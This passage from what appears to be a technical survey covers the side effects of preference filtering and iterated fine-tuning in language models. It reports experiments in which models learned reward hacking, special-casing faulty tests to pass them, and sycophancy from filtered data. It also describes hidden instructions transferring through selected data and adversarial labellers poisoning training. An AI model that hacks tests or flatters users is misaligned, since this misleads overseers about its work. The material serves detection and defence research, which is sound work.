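The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(x,y) only on the prompt and response. About 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure. Subtracting the same expression with an empty system prompt gives

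ln p(y|x,s) − ln p(y|x) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(x,y)⟩, where v = φ(s) − φ(empty).

The instruction therefore corresponds to a direction v, and each training example points slightly towards or away from it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of notes on Shetty's lecture, Syla and Li (2026) state two further assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning mainly moves φ(empty), the model's default position, and leaves the vectors ψ almost unchanged. The second is that different models share roughly the same ψ, which would explain why pairs selected with one model affect another.

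A rough calculation shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose that each pair contributes a vector of length 1 in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between such a vector and v is typically about 0.01 in size, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Keeping the tenth of pairs with the highest cosines raises the average to 0.0175, which is far too small to notice in any one pair. When we add up 25,000 of the selected vectors, however, their components along v accumulate while the others largely cancel. The sum has a cosine of 0.94 with v, compared with about 0.01 for the sum of 25,000 randomly chosen vectors.

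Shetty states a theorem that supports this account for DPO. If the selecting model is close to the student's starting point and the log-linear approximation holds, then under mild conditions any near-optimal student's preferences for y⁺ over y⁻ correlate with the effect of the instruction. This does not guarantee that the student will behave exactly as instructed.

These experiments mainly used DPO, whereas preference filtering normally means training only on the kept responses. The same score can be computed for a single response, as ln p(y|x,s) − ln p(y|x), but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective there, because data for supervised fine-tuning are less varied and tend to point towards some other behaviour. If every example in the rough calculation also has a cosine of 0.3 with a shared direction, such as a formal style, the shared part dominates the sum, whose cosine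 with v drops from 0.94 to 0.06. Pairs reduce this problem because subtracting the rejected response's vector removes much of what the two responses have in common.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the effect of logit-linear selection also depends on the dataset. It made students more sycophantic when applied to Tulu 2.5, but not meaningfully so when applied to pairs that set a stronger model's response against a weaker one's. Six methods other than DPO that also contrast preferred with rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO did on the preference data for OLMo 3.

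An ordinary labeller could accidentally cause a weaker version of the same effect. The difference ln p(y|x,s) − ln p(y|x) measures how much instruction s raises the log-probability of response y to prompt x, and we can treat it as a trait of the response, like its length. If a labeller slightly favours responses that the model would be more likely to write under some instruction, that preference adds up over the dataset, even if nobody wrote the instruction down.

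### Honest responses that increased cheating

In August 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from responses that did not cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with several tests each, including one that required a wrong answer. A program could pass that test only by treating the test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. Under this prompt, it hacked in 28 percent of its responses.
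2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones that a judge model considered honest, and removed any remaining hacks. They also searched the data by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model with the original system prompt in place and another with the prompt removed.
4. They tested both on new problems of the same kind, with and without the hack-encouraging prompt.

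Training on the honest responses with the prompt in place reduced hacking, but training on the same responses without the prompt raised it well above the untrained model's rate. The researchers also fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Compared with the untrained models, training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before training. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

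The researchers attribute the rise to the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of the honest responses mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that a test was wrong. Some discussed a workaround for the faulty test before solving the problem properly. The filter checked only the outcome, so this reasoning stayed in the training data.

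Part of this follows from the target formula, provided that p is the distribution that actually produced the samples. The kept responses follow

target(y|x) = p(y|x,s) a(x,y) / α(x),

where s is the hack-encouraging prompt and a(x,y) is the chance that the filter keeps the response. Compared with the model without the prompt, a response becomes

[p(y|x,s) / p(y|x)] × a(x,y)/α(x)

times as likely. The filter can't make the second factor larger than 1/α, but the first factor has no such limit. If the prompt makes a kind of reasoning common and the filter ignores reasoning, training without the prompt teaches the model to reason that way by default.

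Suppose an unprompted model's reasoning focuses on the tests in 20 percent of its responses, compared with 50 percent of the kept responses, and that the model hacks in 40 percent of its test-focused responses and 5 percent of the others. Its overall hacking rate is then 12 percent. If training teaches it to focus on the tests as often as the kept responses do, but leaves those two hacking rates unchanged, its overall rate rises to 22.5 percent. A model that already focused on the tests 80 percent of the time would start at 33 percent and fall to 22.5 percent, much as GPT-4.1's rate fell. These illustrative numbers show how the same data can push different models in opposite directions.

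The formula explains only part of the result. The target contains no hacks, so a model that matched it perfectly would never hack on problems like these. Hacking can rise only if the model learns the reasoning more readily than the honest ending, which is plausible with 146 examples.

Critics have proposed other causes, including that the judge had let hacks through. The researchers reply that they first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and grading needed no judge. Critics also suggested that the filter favoured problems where hacking was unnatural, so the model learned to talk about hacking wherever it could. Sampling ten responses per problem usually yields an honest one even when the problem invites hacking, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

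It is also unclear how much of the effect is subliminal. The researchers argued that it can't be purely subliminal, because it appeared in models other than the one that wrote the data. That argument is weaker now that work on logit-linear selection has shown that hidden effects can transfer between model families. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a more direct test. One critic predicted that this would remove most of the effect, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable.

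They also reported that training on honest responses without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone with the prompt. This comparison overstates the effect, because a model trained with the prompt can learn to hack only when told to. The researchers also do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

### Where the bound stops protecting

The earlier bound of ε/α on a behaviour's share of the kept responses holds for any filter and labeller, as long as the base model in the calculation uses the system prompt and settings that produced the samples. A developer can also check for such shifts directly by comparing how often the behaviour occurs in the kept responses and in all samples. In the hacking experiment, counting test-focused reasoning would have revealed the change before training.

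A filter that keeps half the data can at most double the share of responses showing any given behaviour. That bound applies only to the kept responses. It doesn't limit how the trained model answers other kinds of prompt, or how a model that fits the target badly behaves. In the language experiment, the kept pairs contained no foreign-language responses, so a count would have found nothing, yet the students answered in another language.

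The bound also doesn't cover further training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 responses, roughly 190 of which (1.2 percent) exploited a flaw in the task's scoring. The models had initially resisted exploiting the flaw, but these few responses strongly influenced them once reinforcement learning began. A filter that removes 99 percent of such responses may therefore still leave enough for later training to amplify.

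### Control models

To separate the effect of the labels from other changes, a developer can train three models from the same starting point: one on the winners, one on a random half of the responses and one on the losers. All three need the same prompts, number of examples and training settings. With enough data and a good fit, the random-half model should behave like the base model, and the other two should shift away from it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

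| Trait after training on winners | On a random half | On losers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Falls | The labels favour the trait |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The sampling settings, a changed prompt or fine-tuning itself |
| Rises | Unchanged | Rises | Poor fit, generalization or chance |

The last pattern can't come from the targets, because the winners' and losers' distributions average to the base model's. If the labels seem to favour a trait, the next step is to count how often it appears in the winners and in the losers. If the trait becomes more common in the trained model without a matching difference between winners and losers, that suggests generalization.

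With stricter filters, the discarded responses make a weak opposite control. Under best-of-ten, the nine discarded responses differ from the base model, on average, by only a ninth as much as the winner does, so training on them would barely change the model. Training on the worst of each ten responses gives a clearer contrast. The neutral control should be trained on one random response from each ten.

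The hacking experiment would need a different control, comparing training on the same responses with and without the sampling prompt. The simplest precaution is to use the same prompt for sampling and training. A developer who must change the prompt should filter the reasoning as well as the answer.

### How many comparisons a test needs

A labeller that did not take part in the selection should judge the three models, since the original one would repeat its own mistakes. In the running example, keeping winners should raise the win rate from 0.5 to 0.549, or 0.5486 before rounding. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain, the required number of comparisons is

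n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.5486 × 0.4514)]² / 0.0486² ≈ 830.

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Each comparison should use a different prompt, because comparisons on the same prompt are not independent. A test with 100 prompts, the number in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, would detect this gain only about one time in six. If the new labeller gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong at random, the measured gain halves and the test needs about 3,300 comparisons.

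Comparing the winners' model directly with the losers' model takes fewer comparisons. In the example, the winners' model should win 59.7 percent of the time, and about 205 comparisons are enough to detect that. This test can show that the labels had an effect, but not that the winners' model improved on the base model, since the losers' model may have got worse.

### Estimating how far the model has moved

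Estimating the KL divergence requires no labels. The developer samples responses from the fine-tuned model q at temperature 1 without truncation, computes

ln [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

for each whole response, and takes the average. If the model in the example has reached the winner target, 500 samples give an estimate of around 0.047 nats with a standard error of 0.014. Adding p(y|x)/q(y|x) − 1 to each term leaves the expected value unchanged, because that ratio averages 1 over samples from q. In the example, this reduces the standard error to 0.002. The correction works best when the two models are close, since a few very large ratios can otherwise dominate the average.

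The limit for the winner rule is 0.193 nats. If the estimate on prompts like the training ones is well above that, the likely causes are memorized data or changed sampling settings, as with an unexpectedly large drop in training loss. The random-half model shows how much the model changes without any selection.

The divergence on unrelated prompts is also worth measuring. The target formula makes no prediction for these prompts, so if the winners' model diverges more than the random-half model, that suggests the effect of selection has spread. This measurement can't show what changed or whether the change is harmful.

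### A panel of unrelated traits

To find out what changed, the developer has to test specific behaviours, including ones that have nothing to do with the rule. The experiments above supply several:

- the difference in accuracy between questions with a right suggestion from the user and questions with a wrong one;
- special-casing on programming problems with a faulty test;
- harmful answers to open-ended questions;
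- a recurring subject or an unexpected language in answers to everyday prompts.

Checking for rare traits takes large samples. Detecting a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent takes about 2,300 responses from each model. If a trait doesn't appear at all in 1,000 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

Testing many traits also produces false alarms. With 20 independent traits, each tested at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant when nothing has changed is 64 percent. Dividing the level by 20 brings that chance back below 5 percent, but nearly doubles the number of comparisons needed to detect a change the size of the win-rate gain, from 830 to about 1,580. Screening all the traits first, then retesting any that stand out with new samples, takes fewer comparisons.

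Reading a model's probabilities can reveal a trait before it appears in samples. In one run described in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student almost never named a cat as its favourite animal during the first thousand training steps, but its probability of writing "cat" after a suitable opening rose smoothly from the start. The samples probably didn't reflect this rise because the evaluation used truncated sampling, which never draws an unlikely token. A developer who suspects a trait should therefore compare the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to a few answers that would reveal it.

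Some checks can be done even earlier, before any training. For any suspected instruction s, the developer can compute ln p(y|x,s) − ln p(y|x) for winners and losers and compare the averages. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also predicts unintended behaviours from a dataset at this stage. In one example, the data carried a bias in favour of Ronald Reagan, and the predicted trends were consistent with those after fine-tuning. Both methods require the developer to have a trait in mind already.

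### Recovering a hidden instruction with SALVE

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which Hu and colleagues introduced, looks for a system prompt under which the original model would have been likely to write the data. It doesn't need a list of suspected traits.

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the words of a system prompt would go, and tune them to minimize the training loss while leaving the model itself unchanged.
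2. Have the same model repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. Build the wording a sentence at a time. Each round samples 16 continuations for each of four partial prompts, scores all 64 by their loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

This works because, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's. If a prompted teacher generated the data, no prompt gives a lower loss than the teacher's own.

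Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers that each had one of four favourite animals, with five runs per animal. SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. An earlier method that also translates tuned vectors into words succeeded in 17, and seven methods that search for the text in other ways succeeded in none. Compared with the model's default prompt, SALVE's prompts reduced loss by about three quarters as much as the true prompt did.

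SALVE also found the animal in data that had not changed the student. For instance, Llama students barely picked up the preference under the usual training method, but they did after the team added 16 random tokens to their system prompt during training and testing. Finding no unwanted trait in one trained model therefore doesn't prove that the data are safe for another model or training method.

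Preference data selected for sycophancy proved harder. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each of five models. Another model then tried ten times to predict the trait from each of the 15 recovered prompts alone, and a judge model checked its predictions. Nine prompts led to correct predictions at least eight times, but five did so at most once. Each of the five models had at least one of the nine successful prompts, so running SALVE several times is worthwhile. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored near zero.

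The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activations instead of prompting it. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but a different one fitted the data better. A single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and its wording can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data.

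Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to have hidden effects, and their proof assumes unfiltered samples at temperature 1. Ordinary preference filtering would probably leave a fainter signal, so a developer should run SALVE on both the winning responses and a random half of the responses as a control, and investigate only traits that appear in the winners' prompts but not in the control's.

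A developer may find a trait and still be unable to filter it out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used a probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, to trace sycophancy to particular training examples. Removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked well against other behaviours.

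## Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and training

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on filtered responses can sample from the new model, filter again and train again. In theory, a second round changes nothing if the filter keeps exactly the responses that pass a fixed test and the model fits them perfectly, because every new response then passes. Self-training on checkable problems can still improve a model over several rounds, because the fit is imperfect and training on some prompts helps with others. Keeping the winner of each pair can continue to change the training target even with a perfect fit, because every pair has a winner however good the responses have become.

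### Rounds as a knockout

Suppose the developer draws fresh samples in every round, keeps the winners and trains a model that reproduces their distribution exactly. After one round, a response from the model is distributed like the winner of a match between two responses from the first model. After two rounds, it is distributed like the winner of a match between two such winners. After t rounds, it is distributed like the champion of a knockout tournament with 2ᵗ entrants from the first model.

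If the labeller ranks responses consistently, the final winner is always the best of the responses compared, so t rounds of keeping winners are equivalent to one round of best-of-2ᵗ. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-32, with a win rate of 0.970 against the first model and a KL divergence of 2.50 nats from it. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-Nᴹ.

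Each round moves the model only 0.193 nats from the previous round's model, but every round favours the same responses, so the divergence from the first model after five rounds is much more than five times as large. The later rounds each add close to ln 2 (0.693 nats) to this divergence.

Repeating the cycle saves samples. If each round trains on 10,000 responses, five rounds of best-of-2 take 100,000 samples, whereas one round of best-of-32 takes 320,000. But the developer has to train five times, and the fitting errors of one round carry over into the next.

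Sessa and colleagues tested the idea on summarization, starting a new round of best-of-2 or best-of-4 every 1,000 training steps. These models kept improving, while models trained towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target stopped improving, and those with the smallest target stopped first. At a given divergence from the first model, both approaches reached about the same quality. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the final version of their method, its divergence grew roughly linearly, which fits the theory that each later round adds a nearly constant amount. However, the reward model that guided the training also supplied the scores, so these results can't show whether people would have seen the same improvement.

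The knockout also gives a limit on rare behaviours. A champion can show a behaviour only if at least one entrant does, so a behaviour with probability ε in the first model has a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^(2ᵗ) ≤ 2ᵗ ε

after t rounds. If one response in a thousand contains an insult, the share can reach 3.2 percent after five rounds and 64 percent after ten. This limit holds for every labeller, including an inconsistent one. Since it covers every possible set of responses, it also means that the KL divergence after five rounds can't exceed 2.50 nats, whatever the labels. For other filters with keep rate α, the corresponding limit on a behaviour is ε/αᵗ.

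### Gain and variety in the running example

The next table shows the results of applying the winner rule five times to the running example, where A is clear, B is rambling, C is muddled and the labeller is unreliable. Each round's pairs come from the newest model.

| Round | A, B, C | Win rate against previous model | Win rate against first model | KL from first model (nats) | Chance that two responses match |
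|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | – | 0.500 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.448, 0.446, 0.106 | 0.554 | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.606, 0.345, 0.049 | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.755, 0.227, 0.019 | 0.548 | 0.700 | 0.772 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.869, 0.126, 0.006 | 0.536 | 0.734 | 1.080 | 0.77 |

The second and third rounds gain slightly more than the first because A is replacing B and C, and average preferences are temporarily more spread out. After that the gains shrink. By the end of round five, 77 percent of new pairs would contain two identical answers, so most further labels would be wasted.

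A labeller who always ranked A above B above C would have raised A's probability to 0.999 by round five. Each round would square the probability of not getting A, which would fall from 0.168 to 0.028 to 0.0008 in the last three rounds. With the unreliable labeller, B wins a fifth of its matches against A, so even when A dominates, a round only multiplies B's probability by about 0.4.

### Convergence to the highest reward

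Ferbach and colleagues analyse the noisy case for batches of any size. A person sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. One round multiplies the probability of a response y by

H(y) = average of K exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K₋₁))],

where the average is over K − 1 other samples from the current model. They prove that each round raises the mean of exp(r) by at least

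[(K − 1)/K] × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward available. This resembles Theorem 5.1, with exp(r) in place of the average preference. In the running example, we can set exp(r) to 1 for C, which makes it 2.33 for B and 9.33 for A. Its mean under the first model is 3.33. The formula guarantees a rise of 0.5 in the first round, and the actual rise is about 0.9.

The mean reward keeps rising as long as any variance in reward remains, so the mean converges to the maximum and the variance goes to zero. If the first model gives positive probability to the responses with the highest reward, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to those responses. It keeps the original variety among them, but the probability of every other response goes to zero, even if its reward is only slightly lower.

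When K is very large, a round multiplies each probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the factor is exp(t·r), which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore target the same distribution as reward maximization with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. This is much slower than the doubling under a strict ranking. If two responses differ by one point of reward, each round multiplies the odds between them by e, no matter how many more candidates the person sees.

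Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in its top class, whichever class that was, the class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Price described the same kind of accidental selection with gold and silver, and here repeating it made the side effect large.

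### Mixing in reference data

A developer can slow or stop the loss of variety by adding reference data to every round, such as human-written responses or unfiltered samples from the first model. If filtered responses make up a share s of the training data, the next target is

(1 − s) × reference + s × kept responses.

If a share s of each round's training data is filtered and the rest is reference data, no response can fall below 1 − s times its probability in the reference data. Under the winner rule, if no response is more than M times as likely as in the reference data, none will be more than (1 − s) + 2sM times as likely after the next round. When s is below one half, this ratio never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − 2s). With one third filtered data the limit is 2, so a behaviour found in one in a thousand reference responses stays at or below two in a thousand, however many rounds the developer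 runs. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding limit on KL divergence for any K, provided that s is below 1/K. They also prove that the mean of exp(r) stays above its reference value by a fixed amount.

The guarantee can cost most of the gain. In the running example, suppose the reference data are unfiltered samples from the first model.

| Reference share of the training data | Where A, B and C settle | Win rate against first model |
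|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.770 |
| 10 percent | 0.870, 0.090, 0.040 | 0.728 |
| 50 percent | 0.351, 0.443, 0.206 | 0.558 |

When half the training data is reference data, repeating the cycle indefinitely gains hardly more than a single round of training only on winners, which gave 0.549. With 10% reference data, most of the gain remains, but the model also keeps producing the muddled answer sometimes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training on a mix that was two-thirds real images kept the class shares roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

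In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend these results to raters who differ from one another and sometimes choose inconsistently. They prove that the mean of exp(r) still improves, with or without reference data.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses another way of limiting how far the model moves. The method multiplies together powers of the best-of-n, current and reference distributions instead of pooling data. Repeated best-of-n then converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete on the logarithm of their win rate, with a KL penalty on each for diverging from the reference. The preferences come from a reward model, so they are always consistent.

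### When preferences go in circles

If the labeller prefers one response to each of the others more than half the time, that response gains probability in every round until the model always gives it. This happens even if the labeller's preferences among the other responses are inconsistent. Problems arise when no response is preferred to all the others in this way.

In one example, the first model answers rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the labeller follows the rules of the game. Paper beats rock, the most common answer, so its average preference is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for rock and 0.45 for scissors. After one round, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. As paper becomes common, scissors gains, and as scissors becomes common, rock gains. Paper peaks at 45 percent in round 5, scissors at 55 percent in round 9 and rock at 72 percent in round 13.

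The circles widen for a simple reason. Writing R, P and S for the three probabilities, one round multiplies their product by

(1 + S − P)(1 + R − S)(1 + P − R).

These three factors average 1, so unless they are all equal, their product is less than 1 and R·P·S falls each round. R·P·S is largest when the three answers are equally common, so the model moves away from that mixture and towards giving only one answer in any given round.

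Each round's model still beats the previous one, as Theorem 5.1 requires, but the model after round 9 beats the first model only 48 percent of the time. A developer who compared each new model only with its predecessor would see nine improvements in a row, even though the final model is worse than the first.

Mathematicians have studied this process since the 1950s, when Paul Stein and Stan Ulam ran it on computers at Los Alamos. *The performance guarantee of randomized perfect voting trees* (2019) explains that the path from any starting mixture of all three answers, except the equal one, moves from corner to corner and spends nearly all its time close to a corner. Averaging the models from all rounds doesn't give a stable result, because the path stays near each corner for longer and longer, so the average keeps moving too. *Mutation and Chaos in Nonlinear Models of Heredity* (2013) credits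 M. Zakharevich with proving that these averages never settle, and reports that averages of the averages don't either.

### Smaller steps and new variety

The widening comes from taking large steps. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) describes the continuous-time version, called replicator dynamics, in which the probabilities of the three answers change gradually and follow a closed loop. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) cites a well-known result for a broad class of learning methods in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Even if the strategies keep moving, their averages over time converge to a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any other.

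A developer can slow the spiral, but not stop it, by mixing winners with unfiltered samples from the current model so that each round changes the model less. Close to the equal mixture, training on winners alone takes the model around a full circle in 12 rounds and multiplies its distance from the centre by 5.6. If winners make up only a tenth of the data, a circle takes about 109 rounds and the distance grows by about 20 percent. Fixed reference data can stop the spiral if they contain the three answers equally often and make up more than 13.4 percent of each round's training data. Small departures from the equal mixture then shrink.

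In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) prove a related result about voting. They imagine an urn of balls, each labelled with one option.

1. Draw two balls and ask a random voter which option is better.
2. Relabel the losing ball with the winning option and put both back.
3. Once in a while, relabel a random ball with a random option instead.

With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the urn spends most of its time close to a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no single option beats on average. Its average over time is also close to one. In a simulation of a voting cycle with 5,000 balls, all starting with the same label, the urn approached the equal mixture and mostly stayed near it. Each round changes at most one ball, so the mixture moves in tiny steps. The random relabelling acts like reference data, and without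 it chance eventually eliminates every option but one. The same could happen to equally good responses when a developer trains on small samples for many rounds, even though they survive in the exact theory.

Averaging over rounds is also resource-intensive for language models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that a developer would have to store and run every past model. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods whose latest model approaches the equilibrium without averaging. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an update called optimistic multiplicative weights does this, and that the remaining error eventually shrinks geometrically. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, as the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors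 does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stabilizes a simpler self-play method and applies the result to language models. Both methods change the training update, which a developer can't do by choosing a different filter.

### Malicious labellers and drifting preferences

The theory so far assumes that the labels come from honest people whose tastes stay the same. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a rival company pays some users to choose badly. Their effect depends on the covariance between the exponentials of two rewards, the one that guides the paid users' choices and the one that guides honest users' choices. The honest users' reward keeps rising if this covariance is positive, but can fall or oscillate if it is negative.

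In the CIFAR-10 experiment, users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The attackers flipped 20 percent of the preference labels. Random flips weakened the shift towards the favourite classes, and their effect varied between runs. When the attackers instead chose the flips that would do the most damage, the generator produced mainly the classes that users liked least. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 across the targeted attacks. Adding real images moved the output back towards the class proportions in the real data, but not towards what users preferred. The theory assumes perfect training in each round, and the attackers knew how many of their flips would succeed.

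Honest preferences can also change as people get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes move a small step towards the average features of the newest output after every round. Without reference data, a response that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. In one experiment, when users initially preferred airplanes, over 95 percent of the generator's output was airplanes after 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats led to cats instead. When real images made up 90 percent of the training data, the class shares stayed close to equal in both runs.

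Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from every starting point, but the proof requires an enormous amount. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiments, their condition allows only about one filtered image in ten billion. With choices a fifth as sharp, it allows about 0.3 percent filtered images. They note that the constants in the condition describe the worst case, and the experiments were stable with 10 percent filtered data.

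The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. The team wanted each of four rare classes to keep at least 8 percent of the output. When the reference data contained equal numbers of every class, a reference share of one half left all four below that level, at 5.9 to 7.7 percent. A reference set chosen to protect the four classes kept them between 8.4 and 11.3 percent with a share of one third, at a slightly higher collection cost. A language-model developer could similarly choose reference responses in styles or languages that the labeller tends to reject.

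### When to stop

An imperfect reward model makes the number of rounds as important as the number of samples. In the earlier example where one response in 200 exploits a flaw in the reward model, repeating the winner rule gives these results:

| Round | Equivalent selection | Win rate by the reward model | Win rate by people | Share of flawed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 0.667 | 0.662 | 1.0% |
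| 2 | Best-of-4 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 2.0% |
| 3 | Best-of-8 | 0.889 | 0.855 | 3.9% |
| 4 | Best-of-16 | 0.941 | 0.869 | 7.7% |
| 5 | Best-of-32 | 0.970 | 0.826 | 14.8% |
| 6 | Best-of-64 | 0.985 | 0.715 | 27.4% |

The best place to stop is after round four. Each round doubles the effective number of samples, so quality falls quickly once it starts to decline. The developer can estimate the peak before any training by using the pilot curve described earlier, which gives true quality at each rank of the first model's responses. Setting n to 2, 4, 8 and so on predicts the result of each successive round.

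The prediction assumes a consistent labeller and a good fit, so the developer still has to measure each trained model. A labeller not used for the selection should compare each model with both the first model and its predecessor. When the win rate against the first model stops rising, the developer should go back to the best saved version. The test prompts must stay fixed, because drift towards easy prompts can by itself raise the scores on kept data.

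A model's samples can lose their variety before its win rate peaks. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) measured variety during a single fine-tuning run of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 100 solutions to each test problem. As training continued, the solutions had fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and their texts became more alike in meaning. The model ended up giving most of its probability to one line of reasoning per problem. Long training within each round can therefore use up the variety that the next round's filtering depends on. Some self-training methods train each round's model from the original weights, so the training passes don't accumulate across rounds. This doesn't change the target, which depends only on the samples and the filter.

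Some kinds of variety also disappear faster than others. *No Model Required* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models trained repeatedly on generated text, where variety in sentence structure fell fastest and creative tasks suffered most. Counting distinct final answers would miss much of this loss. The paper's own method estimates how predictable the text is without using any model's probabilities. In a controlled experiment with repeated fine-tuning, filtering by this estimate worked better than filtering by log-probabilities, though the estimate doesn't track collapse in every case.

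If the model will later be trained with reinforcement learning or used with best-of-n sampling, the developer should stop earlier, before pass@16 on the fixed test prompts starts to fall. For open-ended prompts, the developer can track how often the labeller rates two responses equally good. If that share rises from round to round, the pairs are becoming too similar for more labels to add much.
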